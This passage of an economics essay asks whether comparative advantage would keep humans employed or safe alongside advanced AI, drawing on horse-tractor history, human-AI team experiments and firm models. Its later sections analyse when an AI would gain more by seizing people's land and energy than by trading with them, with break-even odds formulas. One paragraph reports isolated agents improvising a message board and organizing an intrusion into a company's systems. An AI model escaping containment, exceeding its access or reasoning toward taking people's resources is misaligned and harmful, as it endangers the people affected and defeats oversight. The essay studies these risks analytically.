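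The example and the history behind it show that a comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone's upkeep, but they don't show that people will end up like horses. People differ from horses in ways that may raise their pay or give them something else to live on.

### From Leontief to Lowenstein

The best-known comparison of workers with horses comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates it to 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), Leontief pointed out a flaw in the usual measure of productivity. Dividing the harvest by the number of horses makes horses look more productive every year as tractors replace them, and the last horse on the farm looks the most productive. Rising output per worker is therefore poor evidence that workers are becoming more valuable.

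Leontief developed the comparison in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Economists often assumed that someone who lost a job in one industry could find work in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief replied that nobody would assume this of horses. He accepted that lower wages could delay automation, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But a horse's rations can be cut only so far, and tractors can keep improving.

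Leontief's forecast has done badly so far. He saw American unemployment climbing from one business cycle to the next, and it was above 10 per cent when he wrote in September 1982. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that it then fell, reaching 5.5 per cent or lower in several later periods. Inequality did grow, as he expected. His failed forecast is a reason to distrust anyone's dates, but it doesn't refute the comparison between workers and horses, since people who predicted the end of the horse in the 1830s were also wrong for 70 years.

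In a short 2012 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked where the model fails if it doesn't apply. The tractor example suggests that the arithmetic holds. The arithmetic shows who should do which job, but whether the farmer keeps the horse depends on a cost that the theorem leaves out.

Lowenstein, a fellow at the Hoover Institution who normally studies Chinese economic history, extended the comparison to superintelligence in a paper he presented in 2023. He argues that neither Ricardian trade nor competition between AIs is likely to protect people. His main reason is the opportunity cost of land. People like horses, but not enough to set aside huge areas forever to grow their feed. He expects an AI with its own goals to have the same incentive to use the land and other resources that people depend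 on.

Olmstead and Rhode's figures support him on the size of that incentive. A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland. The country used 93 million acres to feed its horses and mules in 1915, and five million by 1960. Farmers also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules had grazed, and used it chiefly for cattle. But people already owned all this land and could change its use freely, whereas an AI would first have to buy people's land or take it.

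The number of American horses has since risen again, to 5.3 million in 1999, almost all of them kept for recreation. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the remaining horses survive because people like them, and that there would be fewer if someone sold an artificial horse that was cheaper and more fun to ride. The page also describes the decline as a massive upsurge in death, which doesn't fit the slaughter and breeding figures, but its main argument doesn't depend on that description. The survival of horses as pets gives people no reason to expect to stay useful to AI, and an AI may not be fond of people.

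### Whether engines were closer substitutes

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. He first argues that engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses and that AI will not be a near-perfect substitute for people. A machine that is better at everything is a perfect substitute only if it is better by the same factor at every task. Engines, he says, were about 100 times better than horses at everything. If one AI can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, people can specialize in economics and AI in software.

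The history of the tractor contradicts him about engines. For decades tractors were what Olmstead and Rhode call imperfect substitutes for horses, much better at some jobs and useless at others. This protected horses for a while. The pulling power of farm animals fell by 35 per cent between 1920 and 1940, when many farms still had jobs that no tractor did well. Between 1940 and 1960, after manufacturers had fixed most of the tractor's weaknesses, it fell by 78 per cent. We therefore can't tell much about how long people's advantage will last from how imperfect a substitute AI is today.

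Tabarrok also cites research on how easily employers swap high-skilled workers for low-skilled ones, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that if one group's relative pay rises by 1 per cent, employers cut its relative numbers by about 2 per cent. The research finds an elasticity just under 2, whereas perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity. Since even people aren't perfect substitutes for one another, he thinks AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people.

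Even if AI is an imperfect substitute for people, adding AI workers could still lower human pay. In the previous section's example, the dividing line between raising and lowering human pay is an elasticity of 2.5. If AI replaced people no more easily than college graduates replace other workers, adding AI workers would raise human pay. At an elasticity of 10, AI would still be an imperfect substitute, but adding AI workers would lower human pay unless the number of factories kept up. Tabarrok's argument therefore needs a low enough elasticity, and the elasticity between two groups of people is weak evidence about machines that companies design to do human jobs.

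He grants that specialization might not raise wages even if people produce more, because the price of what they make could fall faster than their output rises. He thinks this happened to horses when engines made food and transport abundant.

### Tools and versatility

Tabarrok next argues that people, unlike horses, can use new technology such as tractors. Farmers still earn a good living even though food has become very cheap, because a farmer with a tractor produces so much more.

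Horses did benefit from equipment. A canal made a horse 50 times as productive at moving freight, and new horse-drawn machines helped multiply what each American farm worker produced in the nineteenth century. Horses ran into trouble when people stopped investing in equipment that suited them. Manufacturers built harvesting machines to run with a tractor or their own engine, and cities rebuilt their roads for cars. One commenter on the horse essay notes that supermarkets have nowhere to tie up a horse. A horse might get less done in a modern city than in 1900, though it is just as strong. People could have the same problem if offices and factories came to suit AIs that work with other AIs.

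A worker gains from a machine that needs something the worker supplies. DeLong (2026), in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, illustrates this with the steam engine. James Watt measured his engines in horsepower because he was selling them as substitutes for horses. Between about 1750 and 1900, the share of fuel energy that steam engines turned into work rose from 0.5 to 20 per cent. They needed far less coal for each job, but each improvement made the complementary work of coal miners more valuable, until oil replaced coal.

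So far, most machines have needed people, at least to operate them. By 1960 the tractor had cut the labour needed on American farms by an estimated 1.7 million workers, many of whom could look for work in factories and offices that also needed people. Tabarrok expects machines to keep needing people. He suggests that once AI can do a graduate student's work, everyone can run a research lab or a company with AI staff. That would protect wages only as long as the person in charge adds something that another AI would not.

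The economist John Horton, in *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse*, argues that horses failed because they were too specialized and could sell only physical force. Most low-skilled jobs now require a mix of physical, intellectual and emotional abilities, which makes them hard to automate completely. A truck driver may also sell, take stock and make repairs. If the driving is automated, someone who earned about $16 an hour delivering goods can find many other jobs at similar pay. Horton thinks accountants are more like horses. They earned about $36 an hour in his figures, and could get few other jobs at that pay without a lot of retraining.

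This is a good argument about machines that take over one occupation at a time. But horses also ploughed, pulled carriages, worked in mines and went to war, and this variety didn't help them once a machine could supply the force behind all of those jobs. Horton's list of other jobs for truck drivers includes receptionist, office clerk and customer service representative. An AI that is good with language and computers could threaten all three at once. Landscaping and nursing assistance, also on his list, would be safer until robots improve. People have more kinds of ability than horses did, so replacing them takes a more general machine, which AI developers are trying to build.

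Tabarrok worries that if AI stopped getting smarter while robots improved quickly, companies might build fairly expensive robots with roughly human abilities. These would compete with people for many jobs without making the world much richer. He considers this possible but unlikely.

### Owning the machines

Horses owned nothing, so they couldn't receive any of the income from tractors. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Labor in the Second Machine Age*, call this a critical difference, because people can live on capital when their labour loses its value. Tabarrok adds that people who own AI will spend the income on things other people make. The income from mechanized farming, by contrast, mostly went on goods and services that horses couldn't provide. He expects spending to move towards whatever is hardest to automate. His example is Google, which made research almost free, so people spend their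 money on health care and restaurant tips instead.

He also says this could fail if AI produced something that everyone wants, that people can't make and that stays expensive. If people lived mostly in virtual reality, for instance, they might spend most of their money on status goods that AIs make there.

Leontief gave an example of ownership protecting a family. A prosperous Iowa farming family in the early 1930s worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later they worked much less and lived much better, because income from their machines more than replaced any lost wages. The family prospered because it owned the farm, but *Conversable Economist* objects that Leontief left out the neighbours. Farming employed 25 to 30 per cent of American workers at the start of that period and 2 or 3 per cent at the end, so about nine in ten of the families around them had left farming.

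People can also vote. Leontief joked that if horses could have voted, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. He thought people would use their votes to get shorter working hours and transfers to top up their wages.

The clearest differences between people and horses are that people can own property and vote, but these rights protect people's income more directly than their wages. Neither right would protect people much if AIs acted for themselves and ignored it.

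### Horses never traded

Another answer to Cowen is that the theorem never applied to horses, because a horse was property and could not refuse a bad offer. Its owner took everything it produced and decided whether to feed it, so the horse had no share of any gains from trade. Olmstead and Rhode analyse the change as a problem of when to replace old equipment. On this view, horses were replaced as steam engines were, and their decline is not a failure of comparative advantage.

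The objection is correct but less reassuring than it seems. If the horse in the tractor example were free, farmers would pay it at most $1 a day to plough, and its food and shelter would still cost $1.20. It could refuse, but nobody would offer more, so it would go hungry instead of being a bad investment for its owner. If it also owned the three acres that grew its feed, it could live off them like the Amish, however capable tractors became.

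Being property even protected horses in some ways. Handschin and colleagues remark that a farmer can stop the expense of hired men by laying them off when there is no work. The horses on the farms they studied worked an average of only 928 hours a year, about two and a half hours a day, but ate every day. Farmers fed them through the winter because they would need them in spring, whereas an employer has no such reason to feed a labourer between jobs.

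Owners also bred fewer horses as soon as prices fell, and this drop in births accounted for much of the decline in the horse population. Parents don't decide whether to have a child by comparing the cost of raising it with a market price. If wages dropped below subsistence within a few years, the people who suffered would already be alive.

Even a horse whose work covered the cost of its feed would have been harder to employ because people had to harness it, drive it, clean its stable and care for it when it was ill. The Department of Agriculture estimated that tractors saved American farmers 940 million hours of field work and 760 million hours of animal care in 1944, compared with the years around 1920.

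## Subtracting the cost of dealing with humans

People need less looking after than horses because they can get themselves to work and read instructions. But an employer still has to explain the job, wait for the result, check it, correct mistakes, and guard against theft and broken promises. These transaction costs reduce what a person's work is worth, and the calculations so far have mostly left them out.

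In the example of reports and inspections, a human inspector's eight-hour day saves 0.8 AI-hours. If supervising her takes six minutes of an AI worker's time a day, or 0.1 AI-hours, the net saving is 0.7 AI-hours, or 70 reports, and she is still well worth hiring. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both tasks, her day saves only 0.08 AI-hours. If supervising her still takes six minutes, employing her loses 0.02 AI-hours a day, or 20 reports at the AI's new speed, so an employer would turn her down even if she worked for free.

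In Ricardo's model, both partners can gain from trade however slow one of them is. But a fixed cost of dealing with each worker can outweigh that gain, because the gain shrinks as the productivity gap widens while the cost stays the same. A comment in *Will we ever run out of new jobs* warns that AI's absolute advantage may become large enough for the cost to exceed the gain.

The objection goes back at least to 2010, when a contributor to the forum LessWrong listed low transaction costs among the assumptions that a superintelligence and humans would probably not meet. The superintelligence might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans and waiting for the answer, perhaps with other processes idle, than doing the job itself.

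### Which costs fall as AI improves

The inspector becomes a burden only if supervising her keeps taking as much AI time while the AI gets faster at everything else. Suppose instead that the AI supervises her by redoing two of her 16 daily inspections as a spot check. That takes 0.1 AI-hours at first, but only 0.01 once the AI inspects ten times as fast.

| | At the start | AI ten times better, supervision still takes six minutes | AI ten times better, supervision ten times faster too |
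|---|---|---|---|
| AI-hours that her day saves | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| AI-hours spent supervising her | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| What her day is worth in AI-hours | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| The same in reports | 70 | −20 | 70 |

Writing instructions should also come to take less of the AI's compute, since it is much like writing reports. The inspector still reads at her own pace, but that takes up her working day rather than the AI's compute. But watching her work live takes as long as the work does, however capable the AI becomes. An employer could reduce the compute this takes by having a smaller model do the watching.

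Waiting for her need not use much compute either, because the same chips can run other AI workers in the meantime. The main loss comes from the delay itself. If a project worth a million reports has to wait a day for her, its owner loses a day's return on it. At 5 per cent a year, that is 137 reports, more than the 80 that her day's work is worth. At 50 per cent, it is 1,370. This loss arises because humans are slow, and it rises as the economy grows faster. It favours giving humans work that an AI can order well in advance.

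Mistakes count against the inspector if she makes more of them than the AI. Suppose a missed fault does damage worth 10,000 reports, and she misses one in every 1,000 inspections while the AI misses one in 10,000. Her 16 inspections then cause damage worth 160 reports on an average day, compared with 16 if the AI did them. Although she gets 99.9 per cent of her inspections right, the extra damage of 144 reports again exceeds the value of her work.

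People can reduce some of these demands on the AI's time by organizing themselves. Suppose the AI spends its six minutes a day talking to one human manager, who directs 49 inspectors. With the better AI, the inspectors together save 3.92 AI-hours a day, and the conversation takes only 0.1. If the AI became another hundred times better, the same inspectors would save only 0.04 AI-hours a day, and the manager would need more than 125 inspectors to make the conversation worthwhile. A human company that sells finished work could therefore stay in business long after AI had stopped dealing with people one at a time.

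### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would bother with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replied that ants could do many things we would gladly trade for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks, look for leaks inside walls, and agree to leave our houses. Humans can't get most of this by force, and killing the ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

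Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost $3 in sugar, and guesses that $5 a day would tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass in a few weeks, or about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor probably weigh less than that. So a colony could clean the cafeteria for around $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

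She concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them, not because we are more powerful. We can't tell ants what we want or offer to pay them for it, and they may lack the concepts or the memory to keep a promise. AI can talk to us, so the comparison with ants fails on the most important point.

At Grace's prices, if a person could sweep the cafeteria in 20 minutes, the job would cost just under $12, and using ants instead would save the owner less than $7. That would pay for about 11 minutes of human time. If someone had to spend longer than that each day directing the ants and keeping them out of the kitchen, hiring a cleaner would be cheaper.

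Critics replied that a shared language would not be enough. A talking ant would still not understand what a spy should look for. It might break a deal by taking the sugar and coming back the next day, and a few resentful ants chewing through electrical cables could cost more than the rest of the colony earned. Humans do much better on these points. They understand contracts, remember them and usually keep them, and employers know from long experience what people can do reliably. But some people would try to sabotage an AI they saw as a conqueror, and guarding against them would raise the cost of dealing with everyone.

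Communication doesn't guarantee trade either. Dogs can follow commands, but people mostly own and breed them, as they did working horses.

The most damaging reply is that we would stop hiring ants once we could build something that did the job for less. People can't yet build a cheap machine the size of an ant, whereas a very capable AI might build a better inspector than any human. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. But she doubts this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep a range of niche jobs for a while.

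Mosquitoes are a better example of what Grace has in mind. People would gladly give mosquitoes a steady supply of stored cattle or pig blood if they agreed never to bite anyone again. The deal fails because mosquitoes can't make or keep an agreement, not because humans are vastly more powerful. The example refutes the general claim that the strong never trade with the weak, though it leaves open whether wiping mosquitoes out would cost less. It is also little evidence about wages, because the mosquitoes would receive the blood only for not biting people, not for doing useful work.

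### Whether people improve on what AI does alone

Since people and AI can communicate, researchers can measure how well they work together. In most studies, they test whether AI helps people. But an AI deciding whether to use a human, or an owner deciding whether to employ one, needs to compare the team with the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI systems that now look primitive. On average, teams of humans and AI did better by 0.64 standard deviations (a common measure of how widely results vary) than people alone, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone.

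The result depended on who was stronger. Where people beat the AI, teams beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. Three tests from one of the experiments show how this can happen. In two of them the AI was right 73 per cent of the time:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
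| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments. With the hotel reviews, involving a human lowered accuracy by four percentage points, even before counting wages.

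Two years later, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers about generative AI and found the same pattern. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and peer-reviewed experiments usually test models that are at least a year old. Newer models should make it harder for people to add anything on tasks like these, since the earlier analysis found losses where the AI was already ahead.

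Skilled people can fail to add much to an AI's work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment in which physicians scored 74 per cent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. People can also trust AI too much. In another study in the review, radiologists' accuracy dropped from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when they saw wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI.

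The best evidence on the other side comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5 per cent right and GPT-4o got 71 per cent. People who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

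Conversation seems to explain the gains. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice but couldn't question it, the teams did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. But even with conversation, people had room to help because GPT-4o got 29 per cent of the questions wrong. A model that answered nearly all of them correctly would leave people very little to add.

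All of these experiments are an imperfect test of comparative advantage, which concerns parties that do different jobs, as England and Portugal do in Ricardo's example. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, though those studies may have differed in other ways. The evidence therefore counts against having a person make the final decision when the AI is better at it, but it is much less relevant to an inspector who does her own inspections while the AI writes.

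### What people contribute to long projects

Agents that work for hours at a time still rely on people. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked users to recall the worst difficulty in each of their tasks. In 76 per cent of the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, work resumed with a person's help, and in 23 per cent the agents recovered by themselves. People rarely took over. About half of the successful help was adding context or clarifying what the task required, and most of the rest was diagnosing the problem or suggesting another method. Users may remember their own contributions better than the agents', but the pattern fits Imas and colleagues' report that AI workers do better in tests on short, well-defined tasks than on long ones.

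More human control can also do harm. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test using the older model GPT-4.1, raising the level of human control fixed 27 failed tasks but caused 13 previously successful ones to fail. Nearly all of the net gain came from coding. On research tasks, it fixed eight and caused seven to fail.

Some of this help depends on humans being the customers. A person who clarifies a request is often telling the AI what they or someone else wants. If people own the AI, someone will have to keep doing this, though a few owners might be enough. An AI that pursued its own aims would not need a human to explain them. It would still benefit from people diagnosing faults, but only until it could do that better itself.

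Human reading speed already limits some teams. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a "consumption bottleneck" in a small pilot, where the AI produced material faster than the researchers could evaluate it together. One participant called AI a multiplier for personal work but not for teamwork. Larger studies have found mixed results. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which teams with AI performed best, and other research in which adding AI often reduced coordination, communication and trust. These results are about people using AI as a tool, so they don't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

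### When firms stop employing people

The DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence* puts the cost of working together into a model of competing firms. In the illustrative economy by Imas and colleagues, there are six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Firms can run any number of AI copies at a cost of 1 each, and a person who doesn't take a job gets 0.25. A firm with *m* members, human or AI, produces this much per member:

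*L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

*L* is the firm's competence at its tasks, and *c* is its members' average coordination score. The middle part is the benefit of dividing the work more finely, which levels off as the firm grows. The last part is the burden of keeping track of colleagues. If *c* is below 1, that burden eventually outweighs the benefit, and output per member peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 members. Coders and writers score 0.75, so their output per member peaks in a firm of six. If *c* is above 1, output per member always rises as the firm grows.

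Better AI lowers pay in this economy long before it eliminates jobs:

| | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person, working alone, in competence and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at both tasks but coordinates no better | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Average AI lowers pay because AI firms sell the same product and bring down its price, but everyone still has a job. Once AI beats everyone at both tasks, coordinators earn more than coders and writers because they can make teams of very capable AIs work better. Everyone still earns more than 0.25, the pay above which people in the model are willing to work. The model leaves out the prices that determine whether they could live on less than half the cost of running one AI.

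To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the outside option from 0.25 to 1, so that hiring a person costs at least as much as running an AI. In one scenario, the AI's coordination score is 0.96 and its skill at both tasks rises from 3. A firm that mixes AIs with people starts with the equivalent of 4.58 human coders and writers and has none once the AI's skill reaches about 3.30.

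That is surprising, because an equal mix of coders and writers averages 5 on both skills. But by the paper's formulas, the firm has about 11 members at that point. The people's skills are worth 52 per cent more than an AI's, but their lower coordination score subtracts 0.21 × ln(1 + *m*), which is also about 52 per cent, so the difficulty of working with them cancels out their advantage in skill.

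In another scenario, the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination improves from 0.80. When coordination reaches about 0.85, an all-AI firm becomes cheaper than an all-human firm, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once. This threshold depends heavily on the higher outside option. If people would still work for 0.25, all-AI firms with the same skill could not undercut them at any coordination score below 1.

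With only one type of human worker, and under some technical conditions, the paper gives a simple rule. Firms employ people only if

*R* + (*c*ₕ − *c*ₐ) × ln(1 + *m*) > *w*/*r*

where *R* is a person's output relative to an AI's at the person's best task, and *c*ₕ and *c*ₐ are the coordination scores of humans and AIs. *m* is now the best size for an AI-only firm, *w* is a person's outside option, and *r* is the cost of running an AI. The middle term adds to a person's value while people coordinate better than AIs. Once AIs coordinate better, it becomes a cost of having a human in the firm, and the cost is higher in larger firms.

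In one of the paper's examples, people are half as productive as AI and their outside option is worth 0.6 times AI's cost, so nobody would hire them for their skills alone. They still have jobs because their coordination score is 0.95. By the formula, they lose those jobs when the AI's score reaches about 0.88, which is still below theirs.

Today's AIs coordinate badly with one another. An estimate that Imas and colleagues cite implies that doubling a team of AI agents raises its output by only 39 to 60 per cent, though this ignores the value of finishing sooner. AIs also need supervision. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated improvised a shared message board, then organized a 700-agent intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employer choosing between a person and an AI has to subtract the cost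 of supervision from the value of each one's work.

AI has more room to improve at coordination than people do. Copies of one model can pass each other a complete record of their work, whereas a person has to read or listen to a summary and loses details. Imas and colleagues leave open whether AI's coordination score will ever pass 1, and suggest that researchers test this by measuring how much output grows as they add identical copies.

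## Comparing what an AI gains by trading with what it gains by taking

Every calculation so far has assumed that people keep what they own. If an employer turned down the human inspector for being too slow, she would still have whatever land and savings she had before. Ricardo assumed the same about England, and his theorem shows that England does better by trading with Portugal than by making both cloth and wine itself.

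An AI that could seize people's property would have a choice besides trading with them or leaving them alone. Trade can be more profitable than leaving people alone but less profitable than taking their land, power stations and computers. If people own the AI, they and their courts decide whether it takes anything. An AI acting for itself would make its own comparison of the gains from trading and taking, and so would a small group of people whose AI could overpower everyone else.

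Vladimir Nesov raised this problem on the forum LessWrong in 2010. He wrote that comparative advantage explains how to get some use out of an inefficient partner instead of ignoring it. But if you can easily convert the partner into something much more efficient, trading is only worthwhile if you gain more from it than from converting them. People can rarely do this to one another, so economists could reasonably ignore the possibility. Nesov thought that a capable AI with no concern for people might be able to do it to them.

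In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. The argument applies equally if the AI wants only people's land and energy.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong illustrates the choice between trading and taking with an example measured in energy. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. The person has the comparative advantage in videos, so she makes one and trades it for two hamburgers. She saves 10,000 joules compared with making both hamburgers herself, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of 20 to get a video.

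The AI's saving is enough to make half a video, but it could have made 500 with the 10,000 joules she put into hers. Even if she gave her videos away, the AI would save only 20 joules on each.

Armstrong then asks how likely success would have to be for the AI to try to take her energy. Suppose she can make 100 videos a day and the world lasts for one day. He concludes that the AI would try even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. Her energy is a million joules, from which the AI could make 50,000 videos, so at those odds an attempt yields one video on average. The AI breaks even at those odds only if trying uses no more than 20 joules, the energy it needs to make one video.

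If a failed attempt at taking forfeits the day's trade, the AI has more to lose. Buying 100 videos at two hamburgers each saves it 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 videos itself, so taking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least one in 1,000.

Both figures leave out any danger to the AI itself. Suppose it has a million joules of its own and failure would destroy it. By trading, it ends the day with 50,050 videos. By attacking, it ends with either 100,000 or none, so it needs slightly better than an even chance. In general it gains by attacking only if

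*p* > (*E* + *T*) / (*E* + *H*)

where *p* is its chance of success, *E* is what it already owns and would lose by failing, *T* is what it gains from trade, and *H* is what it could take.

| What the AI loses if it fails | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|
| One video | 1 in 50,000 |
| The day's trade | 1 in 1,000 |
| The day's trade and a million joules of its own | 50.05% |
| The day's trade and nine million joules of its own | 90.01% |

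In the last two rows, the trade accounts for a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. The AI holds back because it might lose what it has, and it would be almost as cautious if people had nothing to sell.

Armstrong adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if history went on for longer or if it became more efficient. Whether a longer history has this effect depends on what the AI loses if it fails. If failure ends trade for good, a longer history increases the lost trade and the possible loot in the same proportion, so the AI still needs one chance in 1,000. He is right about efficiency. If the AI needs only a tenth as much energy to produce both goods, the day's trade is still worth 50 videos to it, but her energy is worth 500,000, so one chance in 10,000 is enough.

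### Sunlight for $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, applied the same comparison to the whole planet in 2024. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he answers people who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would reduce its energy by less than half a billionth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence will not give up the sunlight just because it can spare it, any more than Arnault will give you $77 for that reason.

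People might hope to trade their work for the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie were worth that much to Arnault, he wouldn't pay $77 if he could get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would have no reason to buy what people make with the sunlight if it could make more with the same sunlight itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if a superintelligence couldn't.

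He also points out that the textbook arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist. One of his counterexamples is Native Americans. He writes that to Europeans, their labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

One reader replied that comparative advantage never applied to these cases, so they aren't examples of it failing. Ricardo's countries own themselves and can refuse to trade, which working horses never could. Suppose the ruler of England conquers Portugal. He would still do best to have the Portuguese make wine and the English make cloth, but he would decide whether the Portuguese got any wine or cloth.

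The reply implies that people can rely on comparative advantage only if the AI has some other reason to pay them. A conqueror can use comparative advantage to decide which work to assign, but it gives him no reason to pay for that work. Armstrong reached nearly the same conclusion. He thinks comparative advantage will make the AI trade with people who already have some guarantee of their safety, but that trade adds no protection for people who don't. By his own figures it adds a little, since the AI would need a 1 in 1,000 chance of successfully taking what people have, whereas without trade any chance would be enough.

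### The better the price for humans, the less the AI would miss them

The AI's gain from trade depends on the price, which Armstrong simply chose. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video leaves both sides better off. At one hamburger, the AI saves 1,500 joules on 100 videos and prefers taking if its chance of success is above about one in 667. At 3.96 hamburgers, it saves only 20 joules on 100 videos, and the break-even chance falls to Armstrong's one in 50,000.

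Competition among the AIs would push the exchange rate towards four hamburgers per video. If AIs make some of their own videos, they give up four hamburgers for each one, so any AI that could get a video for fewer would gain by outbidding the others. The inspector's wage rose to 10 reports an hour for the same reason. In the earlier economy with 1,000 AIs and ten humans, the humans added about 67 inspected reports an hour and, at competitive wages, earned about 67. Because the humans received almost all the gains from trade, the AIs would have lost almost nothing by ending it.

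A single AI, or a group of AIs that agreed not to compete for workers, could pay people less. This would give it more reason to keep trading with them but leave them with less to live on.

Suppose the inspector owns the land and energy that feed her, which could run an AI for 0.2 hours a day. Her day's work saves 0.8 AI-hours at the start, and 0.08 once the AI is ten times as productive at both tasks. Leaving aside the cost of using force, the AI gains this much each day:

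| What the AI does | AI-hours gained at the start | AI-hours gained once it is ten times better |
|---|---|---|
| Hires her at the competitive wage | 0 | 0 |
| Hires her at half that wage | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Takes her land and energy and lets her starve | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Takes everything, feeds her and makes her work | 0.8 | 0.08 |

At the start, the AI gains more by hiring her at half pay than by taking her land, but at full pay it would gain more by taking the land. It has a good reason to keep her alive, because her work is worth 0.8 AI-hours and the resources that feed her are worth only 0.2, but it gains the most by forcing her to work.

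After the improvement, the AI loses 0.12 AI-hours a day by keeping her alive. Even if she worked for nothing, it would gain more from her land than from her labor.

As with her food bill, these figures overstate what land and energy are worth to an AI that also needs chips. If land and energy make up a tenth of the cost of an AI-hour, taking hers is worth 0.02 AI-hours a day. Hiring her at half pay would then still be better than taking them after the tenfold improvement, but not after a second tenfold improvement.

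### Theorems about an indifferent AI

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into theorems. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, limited by the resources it has put there, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and carries out the plan with the highest total.

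Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live, meaning that every possible state of that region is worth the same to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy that went into making them. They prove that if the agent has enough resources to carry out such a plan, and the resources it gets back let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the people's region.

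An agent that cares a little about the region may do the same. Let *V* be the most it can achieve elsewhere without the region's resources, *V*′ what it can achieve with them, and *d* the greatest difference that the state of the region itself can make to the agent. It will extract the resources whenever

*V*′ − *V* > *d*

They illustrate this with a universe made of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. It wants as many ones as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on the people's region and there are enough zeros to flip elsewhere, it burns every digit there except perhaps one. If it does value the people's region, it fills that region with ones and burns the rest. In both cases, the people lose whatever pattern they wanted.

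In this model, trade is one way to get resources out of a region, and the agent trades only while trade yields more than force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it's reasonable to expect trade to yield more as long as the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

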